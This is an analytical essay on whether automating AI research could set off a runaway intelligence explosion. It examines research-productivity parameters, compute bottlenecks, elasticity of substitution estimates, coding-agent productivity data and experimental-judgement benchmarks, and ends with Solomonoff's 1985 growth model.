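In Davidson and colleagues' simplest simulation, AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors, and the economy reaches a singularity within six years, meaning that output in the equations becomes infinite. They base the simulation on recent trends in AI progress and describe it as a back-of-the-envelope calculation. It starts with software research already fully automated, so the six years don't include the time needed to automate it. It also combines the two kinds of automation, so it can't show how much of the result comes from the 5 per cent.

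The most doubtful assumption is that human work never becomes a bottleneck. The simulation and the 13 per cent threshold both use a formula in which extra output from automated tasks can always make up for slow growth in the tasks that only people can do. But a million AI programmers might achieve little if they all had to wait for the same few people to approve their work. Davidson and colleagues consider such bottlenecks important. They show that growth can still be explosive if AI keeps taking over new tasks fast enough, but that requires automation to go well beyond a fixed 5 per cent. They add that an economy only slightly above the threshold could take many decades to reach the singularity.

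### What happened when coding sped up

Software development is a good place to look for bottlenecks, because AI already writes so much code. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used activity records and data on AI use from more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share their work, to estimate the effects of three generations of AI tools. The first generation, which suggests how to complete the code a programmer is typing, raised the number of commits (saved changes to the code) by 40 per cent. The total increase was 140 per cent with interactive coding agents and 180 per cent with agents that work on their own.

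Much less of the gain reached the people who use software. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) reports that in the study, autonomous agents brought the total increase to only 50 per cent for projects and 30 per cent for releases, the versions that developers publish. Demirer and colleagues also found a moderate rise in the number of new apps across four major app stores, but no rise in total usage.

They attribute this to the human work remaining in the chain and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, a measure of how easily one input can replace the other. At 0, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. At 1, the value in Davidson and colleagues' simulation, enough of one input can always make up for a shortage of the other.

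Suppose that software needs coding, done mostly by AI, and checking, done by people, and that the two start out equally important. The standard formula for an elasticity of 0.25 is then

output = (½ × coding^(−3) + ½ × checking^(−3))^(−1/3)

If coding rises by 180 per cent and checking stays the same, output rises by 24 per cent. Even unlimited coding would raise output by only 26 per cent. At an elasticity of 1, the same increase in coding would raise output by 67 per cent, and output could grow without limit as coding increased. The equal weights are invented, but the 24 per cent is close to the 30 per cent increase in releases that the study found.

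Counting releases is a crude way to measure value, since each release might contain more improvements than before. The usage figures are also hard to interpret, because people have limited time to spend on apps, and an excellent new app may replace a mediocre one. Companies also write a lot of software for internal use that never reaches an app store. Still, the gap between 180 and 30 per cent is too large to dismiss, and few other jobs have had as much help from AI as programming.

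Checking is plausibly the bottleneck. *Beyond Code Generation* also cites a 2025 study by DORA, a research programme on software delivery, in which organisations that used more AI delivered software faster but less reliably. The study can't show that AI caused the lower reliability, but we would expect that result if teams produced code faster than they could test it.

The same bottleneck changes where further effort helps most. In the example with 2.8 times as much coding, another 10 per cent of coding raises output by only 0.4 per cent, while 10 per cent more checking raises it by 9.5 per cent. An AI developer that wanted to help software companies would now achieve far more by building a system that can test and approve code reliably than by building one that writes it even faster.

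## How fast AI research gets harder

Human checking and similar bottlenecks limit how much a discovery is worth, while rising difficulty delays the next one. The effect of this difficulty appears in r, the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

### The record in ordinary research

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors, compares the growth of research with the growth of its results, in the US economy as a whole and in particular industries. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, re-examines the figures for the whole economy. Between 1948 and 2014, research effort grew by 5.15 per cent a year, while the productivity of labour and capital grew by 1.41 per cent. Dividing the second rate by the first gives an r of about 0.27. Bloom's method gives 0.32, close to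 the one-third that Trammell and Korinek cite. At 0.32, cumulative research has to grow almost ninefold for productivity to double.

But ideas can get harder to find even in a field where r is high. In their note on the three feedback loops, Davidson and colleagues start from an r of about 5 for computer chips, whose performance has grown much faster than the research behind them. They lower this to 3 to count only human labour, double it to 6 because better chips also allow more capable models, and then cut it to about 4 because the easy discoveries are running out. So r varies across the "other work" in the definition of leverage, and AI research could easily have a higher r than the economy as a whole without having a higher one than chip design.

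The estimate for the whole economy is also less certain than it looks. Research effort and productivity both rose so steadily that their correlation is 0.974, which makes it very hard to separate the effect of extra researchers from that of harder ideas. Erdil and colleagues calculate that 67 years of data are only about as useful for this as three. They couldn't rule out that the number of researchers, as Bloom measured it, had no effect on productivity. Few people believe that research achieves nothing, but the measure may have missed much of the research that mattered, in which case 0.32 could be far off.

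### Measuring r for software

The same division gives a rough r for software, but it is reliable only if efficiency and effort have both grown steadily for a long time. Erdil and colleagues measured effort on Stockfish, a free chess program, by the number of tests its developers ran. Tests grew by 23 per cent a year and efficiency by 55 per cent, which gives an r of 2.4. When the researchers fitted Jones's equation to the detailed record instead, r came out at 0.83, give or take 0.15. The loop would run away at the first value and fade at the second. The estimates differ partly because progress was uneven, with a sudden jump in 2020 when the developers added a small neural network to judge positions.

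For four other kinds of software, they had only one figure each for the growth in efficiency, so they combined each figure with deliberately vague starting assumptions. They measured effort by counting the people who had published papers on the subject. SAT solvers, in the table below, are programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, and linear programming finds the best plan within fixed limits, such as the cheapest delivery schedule.

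| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Central estimate of r | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| SAT solvers | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

Fast progress doesn't necessarily mean a high r. Efficiency doubled much faster in image recognition than in SAT solvers, but the estimates imply that the number of authors grew by almost 90 per cent a year in image recognition and by only about 9 per cent in SAT solvers. The high r for SAT solvers has the weakest basis. It relies on a two-year doubling time for efficiency, inferred by combining the usual two-year doubling time for hardware with another paper's remark that better software had mattered at least as much as better hardware.

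Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill added language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). Their central estimates for image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models lie between 1.2 and 1.9. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives the three 90 per cent ranges as 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. Only the last range excludes 1, by a narrow margin.

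Chan and colleagues calculate from the averages that, if AI did all the research and nothing else held it up, each doubling of efficiency would take 76 per cent as long as the one before, and the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about 17 months. However, the calculation uses a λ of 1.4, which means twice as many researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. That seems very optimistic, because researchers often duplicate one another's work. With the same r but the λ of 0.6 that Davidson and Houlden prefer, the tenfold rise would take about three years.

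Davidson and Houlden estimate r at 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Daniel Eth and Davidson considered 0.5 to 2 reasonable after allowing for limited experiment compute. This second range runs from half the threshold of 1 to twice it, so it hardly favours either side. That fits the odds of about 50 per cent that Davidson and colleagues give for a self-accelerating software loop.

More data of the same kind wouldn't narrow these ranges much, because some of the known errors make the estimates too high and others make them too low. Chan and colleagues point out that algorithms and computing power improved together, so the estimates may attribute to researchers some gains that came from bigger computers, which would make r too high. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training run, and they treat a more capable AI as a larger number of ordinary ones. If no number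 of mediocre researchers can replace a brilliant one, the true r could be higher.

The estimates also track the cost of training a model, whereas the number of automated researchers a company can employ depends on the cost of running the model. The price of running a model at a given level of capability has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task, partly because of better hardware. Nobody knows whether r is similar for training efficiency and running efficiency.

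### How fast algorithms have improved

To calculate r for language models, we need to know how quickly their algorithms improve, and published estimates differ widely. Ho et al. (2024) estimated that algorithms for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, improved by a factor of about 3 a year. Whitfill et al. (2025) estimated a factor of 3.5 a year for the whole process. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Ho raised his best guess for the whole process to a factor of 10 a year, with an 80 per cent range from 2 to 50.

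Some of these estimates are made by tracking how much compute successive models needed to reach a given level of capability. With so few models to compare, this method can produce absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well on a fifth of the training compute, which implies a yearly improvement of 5^12, or 244 million times. Other estimates fit one statistical model to many AI systems, but Ho's version assumed that all laboratories had equally good software at any given time. Whitfill argues that the true growth rate could be as little as a ninth of what this method suggests.

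OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does much better on a broad test of knowledge. From this simpler comparison, Epoch AI calculates that training efficiency improved by a factor of 2 to 5 each year, which makes a rate of several times a year plausible.

Much of the improvement may come from better data. Developers have moved from raw web pages to carefully filtered text and to examples written by other models. In distillation, a small model learns from a larger one's answers. One early distilled model, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's abilities for 3 per cent of its training compute, though that figure leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. Distillation helps the loop by making AI researchers cheaper to run, but it can't take the most capable model beyond its current level.

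### Gains that depend on scale

Hans Gundlach and colleagues raised a more serious problem in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They trained models of different designs and sizes to see how much compute each improvement saved. They compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. A modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM in training runs of 10^15 arithmetic operations, and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times as large. If the trend continued to 10^23 operations, the gain would exceed 20,000-fold.

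On this account, a laboratory that adopted the transformer and then kept buying chips would have seen its measured efficiency rise every year without inventing anything else. Cunningham and colleagues report Gundlach's figures for pretraining efficiency gains as 1.5 times a year for small models and 2.5 times for the largest.

Most of the 20,000-fold gain came from the switch to the transformer and a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) lists that rebalancing, along with the removal of duplicate text from training data, among the easy gains that AI research has already used up. A developer can make each of these discoveries only once, so future researchers would have to find others of similar size to keep up the historical rate.

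This matters a great deal for a loop that runs on a fixed stock of chips. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only until they make full use of the available training compute. Further improvements then do nothing until the company buys more compute. In that case, an estimate of r from the past record could be high even though the loop would soon stop on fixed chips.

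The evidence isn't conclusive. Gundlach and colleagues' largest experiments used 10^18 operations, so the figure for 10^23 extends the trend by five orders of magnitude. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that laboratories may have found algorithms that suit large computers because they expected to have them. With a fixed stock of chips, AI researchers could look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as academic groups already do to some extent. Ho thinks such algorithms are probably hard to find, since otherwise people would have found more already. He now considers a software intelligence explosion less likely than he did before reviewing this evidence, but he doesn't rule it out.

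Whether r is above or below the threshold depends on which rate is used. The table below uses Cunningham and colleagues' assumption that research effort tripled each year.

| Yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency | Implied r |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times (pretraining, small models) | 0.37 |
| 2.5 times (pretraining, largest models) | 0.83 |
| 3 times (pretraining, Ho and colleagues) | 1 |
| 3.5 times (whole process, Whitfill and co-authors) | 1.14 |
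| 10 times (whole process, Ho's 2026 guess) | 2.1 |

Raising the growth rate from 3-fold to 10-fold a year only about doubles r, because r depends on the number of doublings, which rises from 1.6 to 3.3 a year. Ho expected r to rise several-fold.

The figure for research effort is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues weight each input's growth by its share of spending, which assumes that companies put money where it helps most. Staff numbers at the leading laboratories have grown by a factor of two to three a year, and the world's AI chip capacity by a factor of about 3.3. If staff and chips each took half the budget and efficiency tripled each year, r would be 1.16 with staff doubling each year and 0.96 with staff tripling.

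The 10-times rate should also be compared with a measure of effort from the same years. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort now grows much faster than threefold a year, recent progress is weaker evidence for a high r than the last row of the table suggests.

### How close the loop is to the threshold

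When AI does only part of the research, r alone can't show whether progress will keep accelerating. In the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues described earlier, the main unknown is how much each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index adds to research effort.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored about 154 on the index in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. A point has no obvious meaning outside the index, so estimating its value for research requires other evidence.

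They estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples in about a year. With their elasticity of 6.5, that adds about seven points. In the past, research effort had to triple each year to sustain that pace. For the loop to sustain it without outside help, those seven points must triple research effort by themselves, so the threshold is a gain in research effort of roughly 15 per cent a point.

As Burtsev's model implies, fast progress on the index is poor evidence that the loop has reached this threshold. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score began to rise almost twice as fast around April 2024. But Sunehag (2026) notes in *From Grind to Grasp* that progress can accelerate even while each improvement takes more work, as long as enough additional people and machines share the work.

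Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity increase over 16 points, which implies 9 per cent a point. At that rate, a year's seven points would raise research effort by a factor of about 1.85 instead of 3. Cunningham and colleagues only compare the 9 per cent with the 15 per cent. They don't divide one by the other, but doing so gives the loop strength of about 0.6 mentioned earlier, with a long-run multiplier of about 2.5 if the loop strength stays constant.

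The fourfold increase is the weakest part of the calculation. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that truly speeding up labour about five times would double the overall pace of AI progress, whereas Anthropic says that doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift it has observed. The staff may therefore mean something much weaker by "productivity" than doing all their work four times as fast. If they were only twice as productive, the gain would be 4.4 per cent a point and the loop strength about 0.3.

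Research needs chips as well as people, so a rise in staff productivity produces a smaller rise in research effort. If labour made up a third of research effort, a fourfold gain in labour would raise the total only 1.6-fold. The loop strength would then be about 0.2 and the multiplier 1.25.

The average may also hide a recent increase. When Anthropic released its coding agent in February 2025, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Cunningham and colleagues expect each point to add more as models improve, just as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the first eight of the 16 points had added nothing and the last eight had produced the whole fourfold gain, each of those last eight would have added 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. The survey answer is therefore consistent with either a weak loop or one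 that already sustains its own acceleration.

Company spending offers a second way to estimate the gain. Cunningham and colleagues cite figures which imply that one extra point is equivalent to having 15 to 30 per cent more AI workers. To find the effect on total research effort, they multiply this by the share of the research budget that goes to running AI workers. For total effort to rise by 15 per cent a point, that share would have to be at least half, or close to the whole budget if a point is equivalent to only 15 per cent more workers. If the share were 10 per cent, the gain would be only 1.5 to 3 per cent a point. The figures combine two studies of older models, so they may be badly out of date. Even so, they make a loop strength of 0.6 look high for any company that still spends most of its research money on people and experiments.

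These calculations also assume that AI work yields the same kind of returns as human work did. An experiment by METR suggests that it may not. AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which human contributors spend about $2,500 of labour for each 1 per cent of improvement. The agents found their first improvements cheaply but made little further progress after a few thousand dollars per run. This pattern comes from a single run on a single task, and newer agents may keep finding improvements for longer. If it is common, though, a company could greatly increase its AI work and still get few additional discoveries.

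In a research note for METR, two of the paper's authors call their calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They are least certain about how more capable models affect algorithmic progress.

### What AI companies could reveal

The companies have most of the data that would narrow these estimates. Cunningham and colleagues list what they could publish without giving away much about their methods, and Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making some of it compulsory. The most useful items would be:

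- the training compute of models released since 2024, along with efficiency measurements at several sizes, which would show how fast algorithms improve and how much of the gain depends on scale;
- research spending each year, divided among staff, data, experiments and the running of AI workers, which would show how fast research effort grows;
- the share of technical advances that AI produced, which would show how much it contributes beyond writing code;
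- controlled trials of how much more research people complete with a more capable model.

The trials would give the most direct evidence on the 15 per cent threshold. A company could randomly give some research teams its latest model and others an older one. The effect of a one-point difference between the models would probably be too small to measure reliably, but a five-point difference should be much easier to detect. If each point raised output by 9 per cent, teams with the better model would get about 1.5 times as much done, and at 15 per cent a point, about twice as much. The company would have to give both groups the same experiment compute and measure finished improvements to its models, since lines of code would overstate the gain.

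## Whether AI labour can replace experiments, computing power and human judgement

Any such trial has to give both groups the same experiment compute because people can rarely tell by reasoning alone whether an idea for improving AI works. They have to train one model with the idea and one without it, then compare them. A company that suddenly gained a million AI researchers would have far more ideas but no more chips to test them on. Ho and Whitfill note in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that even infinitely many copies of a star researcher couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes, since they would have to wait for experiments to finish.

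Experiments and other development work already take up most of the research budget for computing power. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. Final training runs took 10 per cent of this, and the rest paid for experiments, basic research, synthetic training data and models that OpenAI never released. At two Chinese companies with much smaller budgets, Z.ai and MiniMax, final runs took 12 per cent and 23 per cent.

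These figures measure spending, not calculations. Chips tend to sit idle more during experiments, as they wait for people to find errors or restart failed jobs, so experiments make up a smaller share of calculations than of spending. AI programmers could presumably reduce some of that idle time. The 90 per cent figure is therefore evidence that companies value experiments, but not of how well extra labour could replace them.

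### How easily one input replaces another

The elasticity of substitution, which was estimated at 0.25 for AI and human effort in software development, can also be estimated from what companies buy. If compute becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to researchers' pay and a laboratory responds by using 2 per cent more compute per researcher, the elasticity is 2. If it uses only 0.5 per cent more, the elasticity is 0.5.

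If the elasticity is below 1, a fixed stock of chips puts a ceiling on the speed of research that no amount of labour can raise. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses the formula from the coding and checking example, again with equal weights:

research speed = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here ρ is 1 − 1/elasticity. At an elasticity of 1, the formula becomes the square root of (compute × labour). The table shows how much faster research goes when labour increases and compute stays fixed.

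| Elasticity of substitution | Twice the labour | 100 times | 10,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.83 | 1.4 | 6.0 | 15 | 32 |
| 0.71 | 1.4 | 3.9 | 5.3 | 5.7 |

A hundredfold increase in labour makes research 10 times as fast if the elasticity of substitution is 1, but only 3.9 times as fast if it is 0.71. At 0.71, another hundredfold increase adds very little. Epoch AI took this value from a study of US manufacturing and used it to argue that a runaway software loop would stop before efficiency had improved tenfold. Estimates from other parts of the economy imply maximum research speeds between about 2 and 100 times the current speed.

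All three rows show the same result for a doubling of labour, which makes the elasticity very hard to measure. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers would show how much each input matters today. But a correct answer of "1.4 times" for twice the researchers would fit all three rows, and nobody has experience of a hundredfold increase in labour.

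Compute can hold back the loop even when there is no ceiling. Ho and Whitfill guess that OpenAI spends about two thirds of its research money on compute. If it spends efficiently, 1 per cent more labour adds only a third of a per cent to research, and a hundredfold increase in labour makes research 4.6 times as fast, compared with 10 times if labour counted for half. Ho and Whitfill therefore divide their estimates of r by three, which lowers the central values from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6. Davidson and Houlden's median r of 1.2 assumes that labour counts for half. If labour counted for a third, the median would be 0.8, so this assumption determines whether it is above or below the threshold.

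### What four laboratories' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from AI companies' choices. They collected data on wages, staff numbers, compute and compute prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 yearly observations.

Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used so much more of it that wages fell as a share of research spending. That suggests compute can easily replace labour, with an estimated elasticity of substitution of 2.58. If labour can replace compute just as easily, a hundredfold increase in labour with fixed compute would make research about 35 times as fast under Forethought's formula, which weights the two equally.

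But researchers may need experiments close to the size of the leading models, not just a certain number of calculations. Those models grew so quickly that an experiment of that size became more expensive relative to wages, even as each calculation became cheaper. If researchers do need such experiments, the companies spent a growing share of their money on something whose price was rising, which suggests that they couldn't replace it with more researchers. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for the size of the leading models, they estimated an elasticity of substitution of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the number of large experiments also rises.

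The same fall in the wage share therefore supports opposite conclusions, depending on whether research needs calculations or large experiments. Whitfill and Wu say it isn't obvious which version is right. They also had no direct record of research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year. This implies that the number of large experiments never changed, and they warn that the estimate near zero could be badly wrong as a result. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, so that version's excellent statistical fit is not very reassuring.

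Denain and Wu's figures for OpenAI in 2024 imply a ratio closer to nine to one than one to three, presumably because they count only final runs as training. Using the wrong ratio would affect the elasticity only if the ratio changed over the decade. The staff numbers include people who don't do research, and some of the salaries come from job advertisements. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, the estimate of 2.58 fell to 0.89, just below the threshold. The estimates that allow for model size stayed near or below zero in every check.

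The difference matters for a loop that runs on fixed chips, because if the elasticity is below 1 and the number of experiments is fixed, progress can keep accelerating only if each discovery makes the next one easier. If discoveries did that, progress would accelerate even with a fixed human staff, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

### Getting more experiments from the same chips

However, the number of experiments may not be fixed. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can train twice as many models of a given ability and run twice as many AI researchers. Labour and experiments then grow together, so it no longer matters how well one replaces the other, and Ho and Whitfill's division by three would be unnecessary. Forethought considers this one of the strongest replies to the worry about compute.

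Better algorithms let researchers run more useful experiments on the same chips only if they can learn what they need from models of a given ability. A company usually uses better algorithms to make its largest model more capable, not cheaper. If useful experiments have to use, say, 1 per cent as much compute as the largest training run, the same chips allow no more of them than before. Forethought answers that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute over the past ten years, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow down. This is good evidence that such experiments aren't strictly necessary, but weaker evidence that a fixed supply of chips would be enough, because staff and total compute were both growing quickly at the time.

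How far AI labour can replace computing power depends heavily on how small an experiment can be and still give the right answer. In Whitfill and Wu's model, if runs at a thousandth of full size predict full-size results accurately, a laboratory can do a thousand times as many useful experiments. They hold the usable scale constant, which assumes that AI is no better than people at extrapolating from small runs. If AI could use runs at a thousandth of full size where people need a hundredth, it would get ten times as many experiments from the same chips.

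In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with the size of the run. A single small run would have greatly underestimated that advantage, but a series of runs of different sizes revealed the growth. An idea that helps only above a certain size would still look useless in every test below that size.

AI researchers could also get more from the same chips by choosing experiments more carefully, stopping hopeless ones early and writing more efficient code. Chan and colleagues add that some algorithmic progress may need no experiments at all. Forethought argues that a company needs only one of these approaches to keep working. That seems right for sustaining progress at some pace, but a very large speed-up might exhaust one approach after another.

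Forethought also doubts that manufacturing is a good guide to AI research. Studies of manufacturing typically cover changes of about twofold in the ratio of labour to equipment, and they measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer or faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. That exceeds the 5.7-fold ceiling in the table. These are only eight people's guesses, but a ceiling below 6 looks low for an unlimited number of researchers better than any human.

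Forethought's own estimate of the elasticity is between 0.83 and 1, which implies that compute would make little difference at first but a large difference later. Forethought also estimates a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software alone could raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year. Both estimates come from a rough research note and are based largely on judgement.

An elasticity below 1 would also change which work speeds up research most. If the elasticity is 0.71 and labour has risen a hundredfold, 1 per cent more AI labour speeds up research by 0.14 per cent, while 1 per cent more experiments speeds it up by 0.86 per cent. Making experiments cheaper would then speed up research about six times as much as making AI researchers cheaper by the same percentage. Buying chips also helps, since the ceiling rises in proportion to compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing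 the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, so its stock of chips is not fixed.

### A test of experimental judgement

Better choice of experiments is the easiest of these savings to measure. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested it on eight research tasks, including selecting training data, training language models and making models resist hostile prompts. To separate judgement from programming skill, the study had the AI system under test only describe experiments and interpret the results, while Claude Opus 4.8 always wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use one high-end Nvidia chip for 40 hours.

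Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, many of them recently at leading AI companies, and gave them the same chip time and the same AI programmer. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt set the score to match. A system that reaches that score in 20 hours instead of 40 has a compute multiplier of 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3 and a 95 per cent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 on average, while the experts' cost $9,123. The interval is wide because results often varied enormously between tasks, and Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than any single figure. The best multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

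The quality of the final results has improved much more slowly, doubling relative to the experts' every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Both trends can hold because the last hours of an attempt often improve the score very little, so a system that saves half the chip time may end up only slightly ahead if it uses the full 40 hours.

In one variation, Jaffe and Sherburn directly tested whether thinking can replace experiments by making Claude Opus 5.0 keep reasoning while its experiments ran. The model began to write down numerical predictions and conditions for stopping an experiment early. It became 1.38 times as efficient with compute, but the total cost rose by 53 per cent. The interval for the efficiency ratio runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the true effect could be zero. If the saving is real, it would be worth a lot to a laboratory short of chips.

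A researcher who could predict every result wouldn't need experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, given earlier attempts. Models have closed about half the gap in accuracy between repeating the previous score and making the best prediction that random variation allows. If the trend continues, they will have closed 90 per cent of it by October 2030. AI researchers still have to run most of their experiments.

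The estimates of loop strength so far included only the labour that AI supplies, and the multiplier adds to them. Jaffe and Sherburn calculate that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index now adds about 15 per cent to effective experiment compute. If AI ran the whole laboratory, the loop would sustain its own acceleration for most of the values that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible. If a third of the money still went to human researchers, the loop would not sustain its acceleration once experiments took more than about 30 per cent of spending.

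Experiments probably take a larger share of spending than that today. If they take 60 per cent, better experimental judgement would raise research effort by about 9 per cent per point. That alone would give a loop strength of 0.6, provided AI directs all the experiments and the recent trend also holds for work on thousands of chips.

There are good reasons to doubt that it would carry over fully:

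- Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems, so the test leaves out deciding what is worth working on.
- A program scored each attempt quickly and with little random variation. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop wasn't statistically significant, and the experts it was measured against had still been able to see their scores.
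- Each attempt ran one experiment at a time on one chip, whereas companies run many at once on large clusters and have to coordinate them.
- None of the 540 AI submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn had classified contained a newly invented component. None of the experts' submissions did either, so the tasks may simply not reward invention.

In the transcripts, the strongest experts began by measuring how much a score varied between identical runs, and ignored any later improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it was more likely to build on an improvement that was only luck, which could waste a lot of compute at a larger scale.

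### When AI improves only part of the process

A simple example shows why the "growth spurts" that Cunningham and colleagues expect from uneven automation would stall.

Suppose that training a model requires two processes that each use 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI makes that process ten times as efficient, the total falls from 100 units to 55, so training becomes only 1.8 times as efficient. Even if that process needed no compute at all, training would be only twice as efficient unless people improved the other process.

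The loop weakens long before that point. At the start, a 1 per cent improvement in the process that AI works on makes training as a whole 0.5 per cent more efficient. After the tenfold improvement, the same 1 per cent adds only 0.09 per cent, because the process now accounts for just 5 of the 55 units. If the loop strength was 1.2 at the start, it falls to the threshold of 1 when the process is 1.4 times as efficient and training as a whole is only 17 per cent more efficient. After the tenfold improvement, the loop strength is about 0.2.

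A spurt can also end because the process has little room left to improve. If a program already uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity, the best possible version is only twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues say that AI will probably speed up easily checked work the most, and that this includes making a finished model cheaper to run but not designing new architectures. Rapid gains in easily checked work would therefore be weak evidence that the whole loop is accelerating. But if AI later learned to improve architectures, a new spurt could begin.

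### Choosing what to work on

Judging which problems matter might be the part of the work that AI can't yet do. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better, and compared their answers with the preferences of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60 per cent of the 92 pairs, while guessing would give 50 per cent. *TASTE* estimates that another human researcher would agree on 77 per cent.

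In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six language models the research literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models did about as well as human research communities at picking broad directions but much worse at proposing concrete approaches. Both tests score models against human choices, so a model with better ideas than the researchers would lose points for them. Cunningham and colleagues cite a more favourable comparison by Anthropic, in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers on 64 per cent of research decisions in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025.

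Thorstad's point about bottlenecks also applies to human judgement. If people still had to do a tenth of the research, AI could make the research as a whole at most ten times as fast. More copies of the same AI couldn't raise that limit, but a more capable AI that did half of the remaining human work would raise it to twenty times.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models this difference by assuming that the human share of tasks shrinks as AI becomes more capable but never reaches zero. Whether human judgement holds back the loop of AI improving AI then depends on how fast that share shrinks. Algorithmic gains that only make AI researchers cheaper to run would not shrink it, so a laboratory short of good judgement would gain more from a more capable AI than from a million extra copies of its current one.

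## How quickly one system can produce the next, and where gains stop

Even a laboratory with excellent judgement and plenty of chips has to build each new system before that system can help with the next one. How much this wait matters depends largely on whether better AI can shorten it.

### Computers that design faster computers

Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI researchers running on those computers take over designing them. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + 1/2 + ... = 4, computers would become infinitely fast after four years. Toby Ord gives this example in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* as a simplified version of a model from the 1980s.

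The original, by Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, concerns the price of computing, which he took to halve every four years. Let c be the size of the computer science community, counting both people and AI, and let x be the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is yearly spending on AI researchers, on a scale where R = 1 would buy the equivalent of the whole human community in one year at the starting price. Then

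rate of increase of c = R × x

percentage growth rate of x = A × c

Solomonoff set A so that the original community would halve the price of computing every four years, and a community twice as large would halve it every two. He calculated that c reaches infinity after 4.6 years if R, the level of spending, is 1, after 11.1 years if R is 0.1, and after 21.5 years if R is 0.01. Cutting spending a hundredfold lengthens the process less than fivefold because the falling price of computing offsets much of the cut.

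This model's assumptions strongly favor fast growth. It assumes that doubling the number of researchers always doubles the rate at which prices fall, that discoveries never get harder to find, and that cheaper computers go on sale as soon as they are designed. Solomonoff thought the critical assumption was that prices would keep falling exponentially, which had so far required radically new technologies such as transistors and integrated circuits. He wrote that for technologies not yet discovered, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past". He considered infinity "a bit high" but thought that growth of at least a hundredfold in 11 years was very likely.

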